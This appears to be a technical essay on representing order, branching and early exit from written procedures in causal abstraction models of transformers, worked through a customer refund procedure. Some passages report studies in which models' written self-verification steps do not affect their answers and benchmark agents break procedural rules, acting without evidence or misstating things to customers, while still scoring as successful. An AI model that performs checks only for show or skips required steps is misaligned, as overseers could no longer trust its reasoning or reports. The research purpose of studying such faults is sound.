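# Representing order, branching and early exit from written procedures in causal models of transformers

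## Written procedures, causal models and transformers

A written procedure is a list of steps with rules for moving between them. These rules, called the procedure's control flow, determine the order of the steps, the conditions under which they run, whether they repeat, and when the procedure stops. Companies that deploy language models often put procedures into the model's instructions. For example, a model may be told to check who the customer is before discussing the account, to verify a reply before sending it, and to stop if a check fails.

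A language model can produce the output that a procedure calls for without following its steps. For instance, it might refuse a request because of the message's tone, without comparing the customer's details with anything. To study whether the network's internal computation includes the steps, researchers can use causal abstraction, a theory from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks in terms of intelligible algorithms. They write the supposed algorithm as a small causal model (the high-level model), treat the network as a very large one (the low-level model), and test whether interventions on the two have matching effects. Current work still starts from a network and an algorithm as two causal models, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), on how the language model Llama does addition, and *Parasite Features* (2026).

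The standard examples in this literature, such as adding three numbers or comparing pairs of shapes, have almost no control flow because every step runs on every input. On most inputs, a procedure with conditions and stopping points skips some of its steps.

### A refund procedure

Suppose a language model answers refund requests under these instructions:

1. Check the customer's identity. If the check fails, refuse and stop.
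2. If the purchase is more than 30 days old, escalate the case and stop. Otherwise draft a reply.
3. Verify the draft. If it fails, write another, up to three drafts in all.
4. Send the first draft that passes. If none passes, hand the case over to a person.

The final output records which draft was sent, so there are six possible outcomes: refuse, escalate, send draft 1, send draft 2, send draft 3, and hand over. Without the draft number, a reply that passed on the first attempt and one that passed on the third would count as the same output, and testers could not tell from outputs alone how many times the loop had run.

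### The procedure as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that returns the variable's value given the values of the others. The arrows between variables are derived from the mechanisms rather than specified separately. Y is a parent of X, with an arrow from Y to X, if changing Y alone can change the value that X's mechanism returns. Here is a first model of the refund procedure.

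| Variable | Values | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, R (inputs) | credentials; age of the purchase in days; text of the request | the case at hand supplies them |
| I | 0 or 1 | 1 if C matches the customer's record |
| G | 0 or 1 | 1 if A is at most 30 |
| D1, D2, D3 | texts | D1 depends on R; D2 and D3 each depend on R and on the draft before |
| V1, V2, V3 | 0 or 1 | each is 1 if the draft with the same number passes verification |
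| O | the six outcomes | depends on I, G, V1, V2 and V3 |

G is a gate variable, meaning that its value determines which branch sets the output. V1 to V3 are verdict variables, each of which holds the result of a check. The mechanism for O contains most of the control flow. If I = 0, O is "refuse", whatever the other variables are. If I = 1 and G = 0, O is "escalate". If I and G are both 1, O is "send" with the number of the first verdict that equals 1, or "hand over" if all three verdicts equal 0.

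This model gives every variable a value in every case. V3 still has a value when a customer fails the identity check, even though the procedure stopped before any draft existed. This simplification causes problems as soon as testing begins.

A solution of the model is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every mechanism at once. Take a customer with valid credentials and a purchase 10 days old, whose first draft would fail and whose second and third would pass. The solution has I = 1, G = 1, V1 = 0, V2 = 1, V3 = 1 and O = "send draft 2". There is exactly one solution for each input because the graph is acyclic: nobody who follows the arrows, from A to G to O or along any other path, comes back to a variable already visited. (A cyclic model, whose variables depend on each other in a circle, may have several solutions or none.)

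A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting G to 1 for a purchase that is 45 days old leaves A at 45, while O takes the value that the verdicts determine. In this framework, supplying an input is also a hard intervention on the input variables.

Interventions matter because behaviour alone cannot identify a model. A lookup table from C, A and R to O would agree with the refund model on every case, but it has no variable G to set to 1. Geiger and colleagues describe purely behavioural evaluation as a causal model with two variables, the input and the output.

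### Aligning the model with a network

Comparing the refund model with a network requires specifying which part of the network corresponds to which variable. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement between a high-level and a low-level model under corresponding interventions need not show where in the low-level model each high-level variable is located.

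An alignment gives the missing correspondence in two parts. The first sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for everything the high-level model leaves out. The second is a map for each high-level variable that translates the activations in its group into a value of that variable. An alignment for the refund procedure might pair I with the layer 12 activations at the last token of the customer's account number and translate them into 0 or 1.

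A site is a place in the network, usually a layer and a token position in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its contribution. The whole vector is often too coarse, since it can carry the identity check along with much else. Single neurons are no better, because networks tend to spread a quantity across many of them. A site may therefore be a subspace, a set of directions within the vector. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how to swap only that part by rotating the vectors from two runs into new coordinates, exchanging the coordinates that belong to the subspace, and rotating back before the network continues. Training finds the rotation while the network's weights stay frozen.

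Researchers can construct the maps for intermediate variables such as I and G by running the network on an input, recording the activation at the site, and assigning to it the value that the high-level variable takes on the same input. For example, an activation produced by an input with valid customer credentials maps to I = 1. The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activation but the high-level model gives I = 1 for one and I = 0 for the other. These maps cover only activations that some real input produces, so they do not determine which high-level intervention a randomly chosen vector should match.

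Once the maps are in place, the effect of an intervention can be computed in two ways. The first is to intervene on the network and translate the outcome into high-level values. The second is to translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model. If the results agree for every intervention that has a translation, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

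Geiger and colleagues work through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, drawn from three kinds of shape, and the answer is true when both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does. There are 81 possible inputs. Checking every swap of one intermediate variable takes 6,561 combinations of two inputs, and checking every swap of both takes 531,441 combinations of three. A network whose weights they set by hand to implement the algorithm agrees with it in every case. Researchers can't enumerate the inputs to a language model that reads free text, so they have to sample.

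### Interchange interventions

Only real activations have a translation into the high-level model, so the natural test is an interchange intervention, which moves an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activation at the site, then runs it on a base input, replacing the activation at the site with the recorded one. Doing the same to the aligned variable in the high-level model gives the predicted output.

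*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds the sum at some location, and then adds the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. Moving the intermediate sum from source to base replaces 3 with 9, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. This is a good test because 12 differs from both ordinary outputs. Making the swap at a location the network ignores would leave the output at 6, and making it at a location that holds the finished answer would change the output to 15.

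They also explain why reading a value off the network does not show that the network uses it. Probing, the common alternative, trains a small classifier to predict a quantity from the activations. They construct an addition network in which one part encodes the sum of the first two numbers perfectly but has no effect on the output, because the final weights multiply it by zero. A probe on that part would recover the sum perfectly. Likewise, in the refund case, a probe that recovers V1 from some activation does not show that the verdict affects what the model sends.

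An equally sharp test of the refund procedure requires carefully chosen inputs. Suppose the base and source customers both have valid credentials. The base customer's purchase is 45 days old, and the outcome is "escalate". Their first draft would fail and their second would pass. The source customer's purchase is 10 days old and their first draft passes, so the outcome is "send draft 1". If we replace the base's value of G with the source's, the model predicts "send draft 2", which differs from both original outcomes.

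The base run ended before it produced any draft, so the prediction relies on values of V1 and V2 that the procedure never computed. Choosing different inputs does not avoid this problem. If both runs reach the variable that the researcher swaps, there are three cases. If the source's value ends the procedure, the base run now ends at the same point and gives the source's output. If both values let the procedure continue, nothing changes. If the source continued where the base stopped, the new output depends on steps that the base run did not carry out. If one of the runs never reached the variable, either the swap has no effect or the swapped value itself comes from a step that did not run. So any swap of a single control variable that predicts a third outcome, different from those of the base and the source, needs values for steps that did not happen. Addition does not have this problem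 because every step is always carried out.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If a researcher moves G between 200 pairs of refund cases and the network gives the predicted outcome in 184, the IIA for G at that site is 0.92. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the outputs of the two models. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that a network can have perfect ordinary agreement and still have imperfect IIA. One weakness of IIA is that it compares only final outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out.

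A network can match some parts of a high-level model and not others. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a data set full of quantifiers and negations. One network was based on BERT, an early transformer, and reached 88% accuracy. The other, an older kind of recurrent network, reached 46%. The BERT-based network realised parts of the logical model that had generated the data, while the recurrent network showed no sign of it. Similarly, a language model that follows the refund instructions could have a site for I but none for V2.

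All of this requires a site in the network to test. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the number of possible alignments for a modern network is astronomically large, because any part of any representation is a candidate. The transformer's structure rules out many of these alignments.

### The transformer as a causal graph

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, the hidden state, and a fixed number of layers update that vector in turn. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, lay these hidden states out as a grid and treat the grid as a causal graph. Write h(l, i) for the hidden state at layer l and position i. The bottom state h(0, i) encodes the token at position i and the position itself. Every layer above adds two terms:

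h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

The term a(l, i) is the output of attention over the previous layer's states at positions 1 to i, h(l−1, 1) to h(l−1, i). The term m(l, i) is the output of a small feed-forward network that takes a(l, i) and h(l−1, i) as input. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's state at the last position.

Within one forward pass, which is a single run from the bottom layer to the top, a site can influence only higher layers, and only at its own position or later ones, because causal masking blocks attention to later tokens. In the refund procedure, for example, if the first draft occupies positions 200 to 260, a verdict that depends on the draft's last word cannot be represented at position 259 or earlier, at any layer.

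Meng and colleagues also show that the relevant information can be spread unevenly across the grid. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran each prompt normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the noise still present but one hidden state restored to its normal value. The noise lowered the probability of the original prediction by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The experiment closely resembles an interchange intervention, with the noisy prompt as base and the normal prompt as source. It concerns the recall of facts, so it does not show that the result of an identity check would be equally concentrated in one place.

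Generation adds one more kind of edge, which runs through the sampled token from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. After a forward pass, the model samples a token, appends it to the text, and computes a new column of hidden states above it. Sampling is random, so a deterministic causal model must either include the random draw as another input or assume that the network always picks the most probable token. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on overseeing models through their written reasoning, the sampled token is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

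Suppose the verdict on the first draft is represented at layer 30 and position 260. At any later position, layers 31 and above can read it by attention, but layers 1 to 30 can access it only if it has left some trace in the tokens. That trace could be a sentence declaring the draft unfit, or a choice of words in which no human reader would notice anything.

The same boundary also limits how many steps can follow one another. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, observe that a longer input makes a transformer's computation wider but not deeper. Within one pass, information can go through at most as many steps as there are layers, and the only way to add depth is to produce a token and feed it back in. Three rounds of drafting and checking might conceivably fit in a single pass, but a procedure that allowed unlimited redrafting could not rely on this, because it might need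 more steps than there are layers.

Even with the edges that sampling adds, the graph of a finite run contains no cycle. We can order the hidden states by position and then by layer, with each sampled token placed between the column that produced it and the column at the next position. Attention edges lead either to a later position or to a higher layer at the same position. The other edges within a column lead to higher layers, and the edges from a sampled token lead to the next position. Every edge therefore goes forward in this ordering, so no path can return to its start. This also holds when a model drafts, checks and redrafts an answer. The network applies the same weights to both drafts, but the second draft has its own token positions and hidden states, which are separate variables in the graph.

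### Which model, and which sites?

A high-level model of an acyclic network can contain cycles. Geiger and colleagues note that merging variables often creates cycles in a model that had none. The refund loop can be written with three drafts and three verdicts, as in the table, or with a single draft and a single verdict that the model revises until the verdict is favourable. The two versions allow different interventions. One can set V2 to 0 and leave V1 alone in the first version but not in the second, which has no V2.

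The high-level model that expresses the procedure and the transformer sites that could realise it must be chosen together, because every arrow in the high-level model needs a path in the network. If D2 depends on D1, the site for D1 must come before the site for D2, either in a lower layer at the same or an earlier position, or far enough back in the text for sampled tokens to carry the influence. Two sites may have many connections between them even if their variables are independent in the high-level model, provided that, as Geiger and colleagues put it in 2021 for their addition network, information present at a site plays no causal role there. In the refund procedure, the site for G may therefore also contain traces of the customer's credentials, so long as moving its contents from one case to another changes the branch but not the result of the identity check.

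## What "verify before responding" requires of a causal model

The refund procedure tells the model to verify a draft before sending it. An author who writes "verify before responding" could mean any of three things:

- Order: the check takes place earlier than the response.
- Dependence: the response depends on the verdict, so in at least some cases a different verdict would lead to a different response.
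- Gate: no response goes out until the check has passed.

To compare these readings, consider a procedure with a single check. Let V be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let O be what the customer receives, either a reply or nothing.

| What the model does | Order | Dependence | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without checking | no | no | no |
| Checks, then replies whatever the verdict | yes | no | no |
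| Checks, and adds a warning to the reply if the check fails | yes | yes | no |
| Checks, and replies only if the check passes | yes | yes | yes |

The readings are nearly nested. If the response depends on the verdict, the check must come first, because causes precede effects. The gate reading implies dependence as long as the model does reply when the check passes. (A model that never replied would satisfy the gate trivially.)

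A record of one run is often not enough to distinguish the readings. Whenever the check passes, the last three models in the table produce the same record of a check, a pass and a reply. To tell them apart, a tester needs a case where the check fails or an intervention that sets V to 0.

### Checks whose verdict nothing uses

Models that reason in writing before they answer often announce that they are checking their work. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured whether such steps affect the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in one written step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

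score = ½ (|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

Both measurements are necessary because a check that confirms sound reasoning may look dispensable while that reasoning is intact. If the model uses the check, however, the check should correct the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. In one example, the written verification is correct, but the model still gives the wrong answer that follows from the altered numbers. For Kimi-K2.6, over 30% of steps on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Most low-scoring steps across the models were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification steps.

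Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) analyzed 314 answers containing 1,704 apparently empty reasoning steps and found that the answer never changed during those steps. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that the reflections of reasoning models are mostly confirmatory and improve accuracy only marginally. But a genuine check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, so neither result shows that the answer would have stayed the same if the verdict had been different. The altered-number experiment comes closer to testing whether the answer depends on the verdict, but it changes the written check, and the network could represent a separate verdict in activations that the alteration does not affect.

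### What the arrows express

An arrow from V to O means only that changing V alone can change O. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, distinguishes the drawn graph from the dependencies in the mechanisms. The drawn graph must have an arrow for every dependency, but it may also have spare arrows. If an analyst draws an arrow from V to O to record that verification comes first, but the mechanism for O returns the same reply for both verdicts, the arrow is spare. In what Makhija calls an exact model, the arrows match the dependencies exactly, so this arrow is removed and nothing in the model records the order.

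Two steps therefore have no order in an acyclic graph if neither affects the other. The refund instructions put the identity check before the age check, but the model in the first section has no path between I and G. Computing either one first gives the same solution.

When both checks fail, the model outputs "refuse" rather than "escalate" because the mechanism for O gives refusal priority. This priority does not determine the order in which the checks are computed. A network could compute G at layer 5 and I at layer 20 and still refuse whenever both checks fail.

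A missing arrow is also ambiguous. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) discusses a graph whose only arrow runs from taking aspirin to having a headache. The absence of an arrow back may mean that headaches do not lead people to take aspirin, or only that the aspirin in question came first. Similarly, a graph with an arrow from V to O and none back does not show whether responses can influence later checks. If no directed path connects two variables, the graph does not determine their order, even assuming that causes precede effects.

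### When a swap can reveal order

Even when one step supplies the input of the next, a badly chosen experiment may not reveal which is which. "Add 3, then double" and "double, then add 6" compute the same function of x, since 2(x + 3) = 2x + 6. Take x = 5 as the base, which gives 16, and x = 1 as the source, which gives 8. Now move the intermediate value from source to base:

- Under "add 3, then double", the source's intermediate value is 4, and doubling it gives 8.
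- Under "double, then add 6", the source's intermediate value is 2, and adding 6 gives 8.

Both hypotheses predict 8, so the test cannot distinguish them. Changing the values of x does not help, because x is the only input. Once the intermediate value comes from the source, nothing specific to the base remains, so the result is always the source's ordinary output. The alignment map does not help either, because it can translate the same activation as 4 under one hypothesis and as 2 under the other.

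The situation changes if all the numbers are inputs. A network could compute (x + a) × b by adding first, or by multiplying first, as xb + ab. Suppose the base input (x, a, b) is (5, 3, 2), which gives 16, and the source input is (1, 3, 4). If the network adds first, swapping in the source's sum x + a replaces 8 with 4, and multiplying by the base's b gives 8. If the network multiplies first, swapping in the source's product xb replaces 10 with 4, and adding the base's ab, which is 6, gives 10.

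To see when this works in general, write x′, a′ and b′ for the source's values. Swapping the sum gives (x′ + a′)b, and swapping the product gives x′b′ + ab. The first result minus the second is

x′(b − b′) + b(a′ − a)

In the example, the difference is 1 × (2 − 4) + 2 × (3 − 3) = −2, which is 8 − 10. If base and source share the same a and b, the difference is zero and the experiment is again uninformative. The two terms can also cancel, as they do when the source is (1, 4, 4) and both hypotheses predict 10. So order becomes testable when the later step has an input of its own, but the tester must choose cases in which that input makes the predictions differ.

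The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related problem in a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. A high-level model that names the wrong input as the cause still counts as a valid causal abstraction, and it makes a false prediction only when the inputs are allowed to differ. One reader suggested adding to the explanation the explicit condition that the inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The same reply applies to the arithmetic. "Add first" and "multiply first" both predict every swap as long as a is always 3 and b is always 2, but a network may do only one of them.

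In the procedure with a single check, the response has its own input, the customer's question. Suppose the base customer fails the check and asks about a parcel, while the source customer passes and asks about an invoice. If we move V from source to base, the causal model predicts a reply about the parcel, which neither run produced. Moving a site that held the finished reply would instead produce the reply about the invoice. As in the refund case, this swap requires something the base run never computed, here the reply about the parcel. The opposite swap would only reproduce the source's outcome.

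### Why the order of interventions does not matter

A tester also can't detect order by intervening on the two steps in one order and then in the other. Geiger and colleagues explain that hard interventions on different variables commute, meaning that the result is the same whichever comes first. The tester solves the model only once all the interventions are in place. In the refund model, setting I to 1 and then G to 0 makes O "escalate", and setting G first produces exactly the same model. The sequence matters only when both interventions target the same variable, in which case the later value replaces the earlier one.

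Makhija proves a more general version, with the main results checked in the proof assistant Lean. Any finite sequence of hard interventions equals a single intervention that collects all the targets and keeps the last value given to each. Interventions on separate variables also commute in cyclic models, according to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), so using a cyclic model of the procedure would not fix the test. Soft interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with another function instead of a constant, would not fix it either. Geiger and colleagues show that these also commute when each targets a different single variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes commuting among the laws that a set of interventions must satisfy to be modular, meaning that one can be performed without disturbing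 the results of another. Commuting holds for every model, whatever the order of its steps.

The recursive interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues define also detect dependence, though they can look like an exception because the order of the tester's steps affects the result. In these interventions, the value for one swap comes from a run that already contains another. In the refund procedure, a tester could replace D1 with a different draft, record the D2 that follows, and put that D2 into a third run. Recording D2 before replacing D1 would give a different value because D2 depends on D1.

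The useful evidence is which variables change. Makhija proves that an intervention affects an outcome only through variables with a directed path of actual dependencies to that outcome. In an acyclic model where V influences O, setting O therefore leaves V unchanged, while setting V can change O. An intervention can also leave a dependent variable unchanged, because effects can cancel. Suppose Z is a copy of X, and Y is 1 only if X and Z differ. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves Y at 0, although Y depends on X. Changing X while holding Z fixed reveals the dependence. So if setting V to 0 leaves the reply unchanged, the tester should repeat the intervention with other variables held fixed before concluding that the network does not use the verdict.

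### Representing order on its own

Some rules concern order alone. A company might require an identity check to appear in the log before anyone opens an account, even if no later step uses the result. An acyclic model can represent such a rule in two ways.

One way to represent the order is to give variables a step index, in line with the proposal of Reisach and colleagues that causal variables should refer to stated times. Let S1, S2, S3 and so on hold the action taken at each step, such as "check" or "respond". The rule is then that if any step is "respond", an earlier step is "check". The order comes from the definitions of the variables, so it holds even if no arrow connects them. However, a graph with a variable for every time may need infinitely many equations, as *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (2025) points out, although a finite graph can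 summarise it if the causal relations stay constant. A procedure with at most three drafts needs only a finite number of steps. To test the indexed model on a network, researchers must also match the index to something in the network that has an order, such as token positions.

The other way is to add a variable for what has been done. Let K be 1 if the check has already run, whatever its verdict, and let the response depend on K. The rule about order has now become a dependence, which interventions can test: setting K to 0 should block the response even when V = 1. (Sequential models extend this idea to a control state that says which step is current.)

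Agent-C, a system that enforces rules on language models that use software tools, keeps a record of this kind outside the network. It stores the inputs and outputs of every tool call and tests each proposed call against them (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*). Because the record and the test are outside the language model, Agent-C's success does not show that the network contains a site for K.

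### Which reading authors usually mean

Formal languages for business processes can express the order reading exactly. In Declare, a widely used one, Precedence(a, b) means that b can occur only if a has occurred before. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) gives its definition in temporal logic, which mentions a and b but not the result of a. A failed verification followed by a response therefore satisfies Precedence(verify, respond). Expressing the gate requires conditions on data as well as events. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) explains that an extension called MP-Declare supplies these.

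People who turn written instructions into enforceable rules tend to choose the gate interpretation. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, agents must confirm the user's identity "before proceeding with any task", which specifies only a sequence. For the tool that retrieves an order, Kamath and colleagues translate this into a requirement that the agent has already looked up the user, that the lookup succeeded, and that the order exists and belongs to that user. This is their interpretation, but a shop is very unlikely to want its agent to continue after a failed identity check.

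*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets an even stricter requirement. One instruction requires the agent, before it schedules a driving test, to verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The evaluation records a violation if the agent books the test when either condition is false. It separately compares the agent's actions with a graph of required checks, so an agent that skips the checks fails even if it guesses correctly.

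Violations of this kind are common among runs that reach the right result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome, but 254 of those broke at least one procedural rule. In 126 of the 254, the agent acted or sent a message without evidence, most often because it acted before it had the evidence it needed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its text instead of calling the calculator that the rules required. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas estimate that 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench conceal violations, though they used a language model as judge and also counted false statements to customers.

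All of these evaluations score what agents did or said. An agent that checks a customer's identity, gets a pass and replies satisfies the order and gate readings, even if it would also have replied after a fail. In that case, the fault is that its reply doesn't depend on the verdict. To find this fault without waiting for a customer who fails the check, a tester would have to set the verdict to 0 inside the network and see whether the agent still replies.

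## Branches and early exit in an acyclic model

When a tester sets a check's verdict inside a network, the high-level model must predict the result, even if the procedure would have ended before that check. The first refund model does not record which steps ran. With a few more variables, an acyclic model can represent the branches and stopping points explicitly.

### A branch as a selector

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of a recent purchase and gives store credit for half the price of an older one. Let the gate variable G be 1 for a recent purchase and 0 for an older one. Let A be the amount that the full-refund branch returns and B the amount that the store-credit branch returns. (This A is a branch result, not the age of the purchase.) The customer receives

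Y = G·A + (1 − G)·B

For an item that cost 80 euros, A = 80 and B = 40. If G = 1, then Y = 1 × 80 + 0 × 40 = 80, and if G = 0, then Y = 40. When the branches return text, the multiplication is shorthand for setting Y to A if G = 1 and to B if G = 0.

The formula predicts different effects for swapping the gate and swapping a branch result. In one example, the base is an older purchase that cost 80, so Y = 40, and the source is a recent purchase that cost 50, so Y = 50. Swapping the source's G into the base gives Y = 80, an amount that neither customer received. Swapping in the source's A leaves Y at 40, because the base's gate multiplies A by zero. Swapping A is therefore informative only when the base has G = 1.

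### A selector without a gate

The same formula can appear when researchers simplify a network that contains no explicit branch. Geiger and colleagues work through a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
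- Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

For inputs 3 and 7, the intermediate values are 0, 4 and 10, and Z = 7. The network adds half the difference between the numbers to half their sum, which always gives the larger number.

Geiger and colleagues simplify this model in three steps. They remove Y3 and let Z depend on the inputs directly. They merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable, Y*, which holds both values as a pair. Finally they merge the values of Y*, so that it equals 1 if Y1 > 0 and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the condition as Y1 ≥ 0, which would make Y* always 1, because ReLU never returns a negative number.) The result is a binary selector:

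Z = Y*·x1 + (1 − Y*)·x2

This selector agrees with the network on every pair of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network. However, it fails under an interchange intervention. Let the base be (3, 7) and the source (7, 3). The source has Y* = 1, so according to the selector the base run should return x1, which is 3. In the network, the swap replaces the pair (0, 4) with (4, 0) and leaves the sum at 10, so Z = ½(4 + 0 + 10) = 7. The network uses the size of the difference in the same way whichever number is larger, and it does not choose between x1 and x2. A selector may therefore reproduce every ordinary output without corresponding to a gate in the network. To establish a gate, a tester has to change its value and see the network switch branches.

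### Early exit with a halt flag

A stopping point is a branch that affects everything after it. Let E_t equal 1 if step t orders a stop and 0 otherwise. The halt flag after step t is

H_t = max(H_(t−1), E_t), with H_0 = 0

If only the second of three steps triggers a stop, E takes the values 0, 1, 0 and H takes the values 0, 1, 1. Once H is 1, it can't return to 0, because the maximum always includes its previous value.

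Variables that belong to later steps then take the inactive value ⊥, which means that the step did not run. It has to differ from the variable's ordinary values. V1 = 0 means that the draft failed verification and the model must write another, whereas V1 = ⊥ means that there was no draft to verify. An earlier notation for probabilistic models, which Minka and Winn (2008), in *Gates*, introduced, has a similar device: variables inside a part of the model that is switched off revert to false or zero. For a verdict variable, that default would make a check that never ran look like a failed one. (Geiger and colleagues also use the symbol ⊥, but for other purposes, such as labelling the part of a network that the high-level model leaves out.)

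Here is the refund procedure up to the verdict on the first draft, where A is again the age of the purchase. The outcome "redraft" stands for everything that happens in later attempts.

| Variable | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| I | 1 if C matches the customer's record, otherwise 0 |
| E1 | 1 if I = 0, otherwise 0 |
| H1 | max(0, E1) |
| G | ⊥ if H1 = 1; otherwise 1 if A is at most 30, and 0 if not |
| E2 | 1 if G = 0, otherwise 0 |
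| H2 | max(H1, E2) |
| D1 | ⊥ if H2 = 1; otherwise a draft that depends on R |
| V1 | ⊥ if H2 = 1; otherwise 1 if D1 passes verification, and 0 if not |
| O | "refuse" if H1 = 1; otherwise "escalate" if H2 = 1; otherwise "send draft 1" if V1 = 1, "redraft" if V1 = 0, and "error" if V1 = ⊥ |

For a customer with the wrong credentials, I = 0, so E1 and H1 equal 1. G is then ⊥, E2 is 0, H2 stays at 1, D1 and V1 are ⊥, and O is "refuse". The value "error" never occurs on an ordinary input, but the mechanism must include it because a tester can set H2 to 0 and V1 to ⊥ at once, and the written procedure doesn't cover that combination.

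The graph is still acyclic, but early exit has turned part of the procedure's order into a dependence. The age check now runs only if the identity check has passed, so the graph has a path from I through E1 and H1 to G, which the first refund model lacked.

### Skipping and selecting

The halt-flag model uses skipping, which means that the steps after a stop are never carried out. The alternative is selecting, where every step is carried out and O uses only the results it needs. Deleting the ⊥ clauses from the mechanisms for G, D1 and V1 gives a selecting version of the same procedure. Both versions produce the same outcome for every customer.

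A transformer can't save work by skipping a step within a single forward pass, because every layer updates every position whatever the input. The site for V1 therefore contains some activation even when the customer has failed the identity check. Skipping can only mean that this activation holds no verdict that later computation could use, so an alignment for the skipping version has to translate some activations into ⊥. Researchers can find these by recording activations on inputs for which the causal model skips the step, as long as no refused customer produces the same activation as a customer whose draft was verified.

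We can see which interventions distinguish the two versions by considering a customer who fails the identity check, whose purchase is 10 days old, and whose first draft would have passed.

| Intervention | Skipping predicts | Selecting predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Set V1 to 0 | refuse | refuse |
| Release the exit by setting H1 to 0 | send draft 1 | send draft 1 |
| Release the exit, but hold G, D1 and V1 at their values from the stopped run | error | send draft 1 |

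Changing the verdict has no effect in either version because the procedure has already stopped. Releasing the exit changes the outcome in both. Under skipping, the release lets the later steps run, and they produce the verdict that the selecting version already had. The versions differ in V1, which changes from ⊥ to 1 under skipping and stays at 1 under selecting. A tester could look for a change in the activation at V1's site, but the activation may also change for reasons unrelated to the verdict.

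Holding the later variables fixed makes the versions differ in their outputs, because the released run can use the later results under selecting, but those results are missing under skipping. "Error" is a weak prediction for a real network, which will produce some output anyway, so it is better to compare two refused customers. Suppose both purchases are recent, but the first draft would pass for Ana and fail for Ben. After release with the later variables held, selecting predicts "send draft 1" for Ana and "redraft" for Ben, while skipping predicts that the difference between their unwritten drafts has no effect on the outcome.

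The tester can also leave the exit unchanged and copy the contents of V1's site, first from Ana's run and then from Ben's, into the run of a customer whose draft the model did verify. Under selecting, Ana's and Ben's would-be verdicts decide what that customer receives. Under skipping, both runs supply ⊥, so the two copies have the same effect.

Within a forward pass, a swap affects only higher layers. If the tester releases the exit at a site above those for G, D1 and V1, these variables keep their old values, so a plain release is enough to distinguish skipping from selecting. If the release site is below them, the tester must also hold these variables fixed.

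A network might also select at some steps and skip others. For example, it could compare the purchase date with the limit for every customer but evaluate a reply only for those entitled to one. The tests therefore have to be done separately for G and V1.

### Dependencies that hold only in some cases

Neither version of the graph shows which dependencies hold for a particular customer, because the arrows stand for every possible dependence. In the halt-flag model, the graph has a path from the request R through D1 and V1 to O, even for a refused customer, for whom R has no effect on O.

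The technical name for this pattern is context-specific independence. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define it for probabilistic models. A context c is an assignment of values to some variables. Variables X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

whenever the values on which the left side is conditioned have positive probability. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of the context variables, whereas here it needs to hold only for the values in c. In the refund procedure, O is independent of R in the context I = 0, but not in the context I = 1.

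To find what follows from such independencies, Boutilier and colleagues delete every arrow that has no effect in the given context (a "vacuous" arrow), then apply the usual graphical test for independence to what remains. They prove that every independence found this way holds.

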